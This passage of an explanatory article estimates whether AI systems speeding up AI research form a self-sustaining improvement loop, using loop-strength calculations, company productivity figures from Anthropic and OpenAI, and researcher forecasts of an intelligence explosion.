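The shrinking returns to higher levels in the tower model do not rule out runaway improvement, because runaway improvement does not require many levels. If better AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems enough, that single loop will accelerate even if nobody ever builds a useful meta-meta-learner.

The loop does not need a self-referential learner either. In most current AI research, a finished model helps people and other programs design the next model, which a conventional optimiser then trains. The finished model never changes its own weights, but it can still be part of a loop with L above 1 because its work affects how good its successor is.

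A self-referential design guarantees only that a path exists from the system to its own improver. In the diagrams of Cunningham and colleagues, this path would be an arrow whose number could be anything, including zero. EURISKO could edit its own control loop, but those edits only produced bugs. Self-reference can remove one kind of bottleneck, a hand-written improver that is no longer good enough. This helped the hyperagents on tasks for which nobody had adapted the instructions. Self-reference does not remove the bottleneck if chips or experiments limit the pace of improvement.

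### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues attempted a rough estimate in September 2026. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), which evaluates frontier AI systems, that they want to know whether their capability forecasts should include an acceleration. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that r is 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. From past models, they estimate that making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index.

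If 6.5 points of capability raise research effort by as much as efficiency has just risen, the next gain will be as large and arrive as quickly. To reach this threshold, each point must add about 15 per cent to research effort. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

No one has directly measured whether self-referential learning leads to runaway improvement. Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers, surveyed for the report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent needed for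 the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so on their reading the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

The gap is less certain than it looks because the inputs could be too high or too low. The loop strength L is the natural logarithm of the productivity gain, divided by 16, then multiplied by 6.5 and by r. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

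| Assumptions | Loop strength L |
|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain, r = 1 | 0.56 |
| Twofold gain, r = 1 | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain, but human labour is a third of research effort, r = 1 | 0.19 |
| Fourfold gain, r = 1.9 | 1.07 |

The twofold gain is the upper end of the range that technical workers gave in a METR survey. Faster engineers do not create more chips, so the third row adjusts for this using an older estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. The last row uses the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for r, and its result passes the threshold. That result is probably too high because it combines two favourable assumptions, but the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of r = 1.

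The nine per cent gain per point is also an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight would have been worth 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could hardly help them at all. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

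Runaway improvement might also be narrow. AI could get better and better at the tasks that speed up AI research without improving as fast at work whose results are hard to check. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate with much less effect on the wider economy, at least until some discovery carried over to other kinds of work.

### What the laboratories measure

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic notes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show this effect, and uses its own records instead. The table combines figures from several company publications, as reported by Cunningham et al. and Chan et al.

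| Measure | Company | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | Anthropic | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Lines of merged code per engineer per day | Anthropic | 1 (2024, as the baseline) | About 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at choosing what to do next | Anthropic | 50% (models from 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
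| Share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Internal coding by AI as a share of research computing | OpenAI | 1 (early 2026, as the baseline) | 100 (July 2026) |

These are large changes, but none of them measures how fast AI is improving. Lines of code are a poor guide to progress because AI makes long programs easy to produce. OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the computing it gives to AI coders suggests that the company finds them valuable, but the rise measures an input rather than progress.

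Anthropic's 26 per cent is closer to what we want to know. If AI did this share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. The effect could be smaller if AI mostly does extra work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, or larger if it also helps people with the remaining 74 per cent. The figure rose very quickly in five months, though, and the same formula gives a tenfold speed-up at 90 per cent. Most of the acceleration would come near the end, as AI takes over the last slow tasks.

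Chan and colleagues describe recent AI progress as rapid but largely steady. If automation has risen sharply while the pace has stayed steady, the automated tasks may not have been the ones holding research back. Or AI's help may be making up for discoveries becoming harder, or its effects may not have reached released models yet.

The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that a software-driven explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation. Based on some tentative extrapolations, they say AI might complete months-long research projects by itself by mid-2028. They also say, citing Cunningham and colleagues, that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it, so the two papers should be counted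 as one estimate of the loop's present strength. Some of the authors work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, which gives them better information but also an interest in how the public sees that work.

Researchers' opinions seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers three futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI keeps multiplying what people can do while they set the direction. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people. The company believes it is on the second path and thinks a stall is unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far.

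Forecasts that can be checked later are rarer. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a system might build its successor no faster than earlier systems were built.

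Better data could narrow the range a lot. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much any laboratory spends on running AI systems as researchers, although the strength of the loop depends on this spending. They propose experiments that randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.
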